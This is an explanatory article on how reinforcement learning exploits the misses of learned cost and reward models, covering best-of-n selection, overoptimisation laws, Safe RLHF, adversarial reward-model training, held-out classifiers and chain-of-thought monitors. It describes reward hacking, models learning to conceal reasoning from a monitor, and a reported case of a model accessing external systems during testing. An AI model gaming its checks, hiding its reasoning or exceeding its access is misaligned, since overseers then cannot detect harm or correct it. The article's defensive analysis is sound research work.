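Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and every harmful answer earns a higher reward than any harmless one, perhaps because it does more of what the user asked. A harm classifier accepts all 900 harmless answers and misses 2% of the harmful ones, so only 2 of the 902 answers it accepts (0.22%) are harmful. But a program that picks the accepted answer with the highest reward will always pick one of those 2.

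A smaller batch may not contain a miss. If misses occur at random, each answer has a 0.2% chance of being harmful and accepted, so the chance that the best accepted answer out of n is harmful is 1 − 0.998^n. The table compares this chance with the chance under a cost model that misses a tenth as many harmful answers.

| Answers sampled | Cost model misses 2% | Cost model misses 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
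| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

A cost model that is ten times better gives the same protection against ten times as many samples.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes what the language model writes. Trainers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

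new probability ∝ old probability · exp[(reward − λ · cost) / κ]

Suppose the harmful answers that the cost model misses earn 1 more unit of reward than harmless ones and have the same cost. Suppose also that λ is high enough that the harmful answers the cost model catches are very rare. The table shows how common harmful answers then become among those the cost model accepts.

| Strength of the penalty, κ | Harmful share of accepted answers |
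|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The multiplier does not show this, because it responds to the cost model's measured cost, which stays within the limit even when 98% of the answers are harmful.

Real misses probably have something in common, which makes matters worse. If training rewards a few answers of a kind that the cost model misses, the language model will write more of that kind, and the cost model will miss most of those too.

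The example assumes that harmful answers earn more reward than harmless ones. If they earned less, training would make them rarer even without a cost model.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimisation exploits the errors of reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

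The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is called over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Let D be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The gold score followed two formulas:

picking the best of n answers: gold score = D · (a − b · D)

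reinforcement learning: gold score = D · (a − b · ln D)

Here a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. When picking the best of n, the gold score peaks at D = a / 2b, and beyond D = a / b it is lower than before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000.

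Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Penalising movement away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. In the example above, a high κ likewise limits the harm by limiting how much the model changes.

Gao and colleagues also used the second formula to predict how much retraining helps. If the trainer splits the same distance D into k stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the final gold score rises by b · D · ln k. With invented values of 1 for a, 0.3 for b and 10 for D, the final score is 3.1 with one reward model, 5.2 with two and 7.3 with four. They didn't test this prediction. It assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

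Something similar probably happens to a cost model, which is also a learned substitute for human judgment, but this study tested only reward models. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect.

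### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, retrained a cost model between rounds of training. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that often gave harmful answers, and repeated these steps three times:

1. Attack the latest language model and add the prompts that worked to the collection. They skipped this step in the first round.
2. Have the latest model answer the prompts. Crowdworkers label each answer as harmful or harmless, and rank the answers separately for harm and for helpfulness.
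3. Train a new reward model and a new cost model on these labels.
4. Train the language model under the cost limit.

The cost model learned from both the rankings and the labels. It gives an answer with cost C a 1 / (1 + e^−C) chance of being harmful, so C is a log-odds score like the spam score in the first section. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. A cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance of harm.

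The table, calculated from Dai and colleagues' counts of labelled pairs, shows how many of the newly labelled answers were harmful at the start of each round.

| Labels collected for | Model that wrote the answers | Prompts from attacks | Answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Alpaca-7B | 0 | 51% |
| Round 2 | Model after round 1 | 464 | 30% |
| Round 3 | Model after round 2 | 636 | 11% |

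The prompts changed between rounds, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Adding successful attacks should raise the share of harmful answers, and adding prompts the model already handled safely should lower it. On a separate set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after round 3. People also rated the final model more helpful.

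That is a large improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from retraining the cost model. Each round also gave the language model more training, and no comparison run had the extra training without the new labels.

The cost models also seemed to get worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. Their accuracy was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. If 11% of the test answers in round 3 were harmful, as in the labelled pairs, a classifier that labelled every answer harmless would have been 89% accurate. The remaining harmful answers were probably harder to recognise. Some refused a request but gave harmful information in the refusal.

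Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the cost instead of an adjustable multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved either harmlessness or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Moderate weights did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable multiplier.

### Relabelling what the model writes now

A trainer who wants to find misses has to choose which answers people label rather than sample them at random. In the example with 1,000 answers, labelling the two accepted answers with the highest rewards finds both misses, while labelling 100 of the 902 accepted answers at random has a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two misses.

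Misses also get easier to find as training exploits them. Once 25% of the accepted answers are harmful, labelling 100 of them at random should turn up about 25 harmful ones. The labelled answers have to come from the current model, because answers it wrote before training would contain few misses, and the labeller has to be able to recognise the harm.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a language model wrote something harmful and the reward model scored it highly. They retrained the reward model on these answers, along with harmful text that another model had written, and then retrained the language model. They argue that the reward model has to be retrained first, because otherwise it would go on rewarding the same harmful answers. To keep the language model from refusing too much, they also included harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They report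 that the language model became substantially safer and kept its abilities, but another language model judged the safety of the answers.

A trainer can also look for misses before training the language model, much as Li and Vorobeychik retrained a spam filter on disguises a program had generated. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scored highly. They added about 1,000 of these per round to the reward model's training data, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. Trainers could then optimise a language model against the new reward model for three times as many steps before its answers got worse.

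That delays over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. The study was also about the general quality of answers, not harm. A different attack might still have found errors after the second round.

Other trainers update the two models in alternation throughout a run. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind "tank" after some number of batches, even with fresh feedback. Going back to an earlier copy of the language model or slowing the training prevented the collapse, but the paper's small change to the training rule gave better results. A simulator provided the feedback in this experiment.

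Labelling everything is too expensive, so some methods train several reward models and ask for labels where they disagree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a version that samples up to 200 examples of the current model's behaviour at each iteration and labels the pairs with the most disagreement. This approach would miss a harmful answer that all the reward models score as harmless. Frequent retraining also doesn't guarantee that the process stabilises, because the language model may respond too strongly to each change in the cost model.

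### How this adversary differs from a spammer

A spammer testing messages against a filter learns only whether each one got through. A language model in training gets a numerical score for every answer, and the training program uses that score to adjust the model directly. Dai and colleagues' settings imply roughly 30,000 scored answers in the first round, compared with the 3,083 probes that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed to find a list of good words for a naive Bayes filter. The model doesn't need extra accounts to get these scores, nobody bans it for writing a harmful answer, and the trainer pays for the computing.

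In other ways the trainer has far more control than a mail provider. A spammer who finds a gap in a filter can save the trick, sell it, or wait until the provider stops looking. A language model in training normally has no income or accomplices, and its only record of what worked is the changes that training has made to it. The trainer can read every answer and freeze the model while people investigate. Unlike a mail provider, the trainer can also erase what the adversary has learned, by going back to a copy saved before the model began exploiting the cost model.

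Developers do stop training runs, although not always because of a cost model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A model that can use tools may therefore affect systems outside the run in ways a trainer can't undo by restoring a saved copy of the model. OpenAI said its monitoring had focused especially on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest.

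### Keeping a second classifier out of training

A trainer can also use a second classifier only to check the results of training. If it misses 2% of harmful answers and its mistakes differ from the cost model's, it has a 98% chance of flagging each of the two harmful answers in the example. Training doesn't favour answers that get past it, because its score doesn't affect the reward.

Dai and colleagues did something like this with a cost model trained on labels from all three rounds, which they used to compare language models but not to train them. The crowdworkers' judgments were a better check, because this cost model shared many labels with the ones used in training and may have missed some of the same harmful responses.

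Bukharin and colleagues' results suggest that even a similar second model can help. They compared two reward models trained on the same data in different orders. For ordinary answers, the gap between the models' scores was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of −0.05. For answers from their attack, the correlation was −0.70, so a larger gap tended to mean a poorer answer. But the attack searched for answers on which the two models disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to errors that both models share.

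A held-out classifier also becomes less useful each time the trainer acts on its results. Suppose every training run produces a harmful model and the classifier detects 98% of them. If the trainer keeps starting new runs until one passes, there is a 64% chance that a harmful model passes within 50 runs. The trainer has selected for the classifier's misses, even though its score was never part of the reward. Retraining the cost model on what the held-out classifier flags also brings its judgments into training, so the trainer would need a new classifier or human reviewers for the next check.

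The same problem affects monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor looks for. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it aims to avoid grading the chain of thought, because grading it could teach a model to write misleading reasoning.

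Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that automated graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, and OpenAI says it is working on better internal processes to prevent further accidents.
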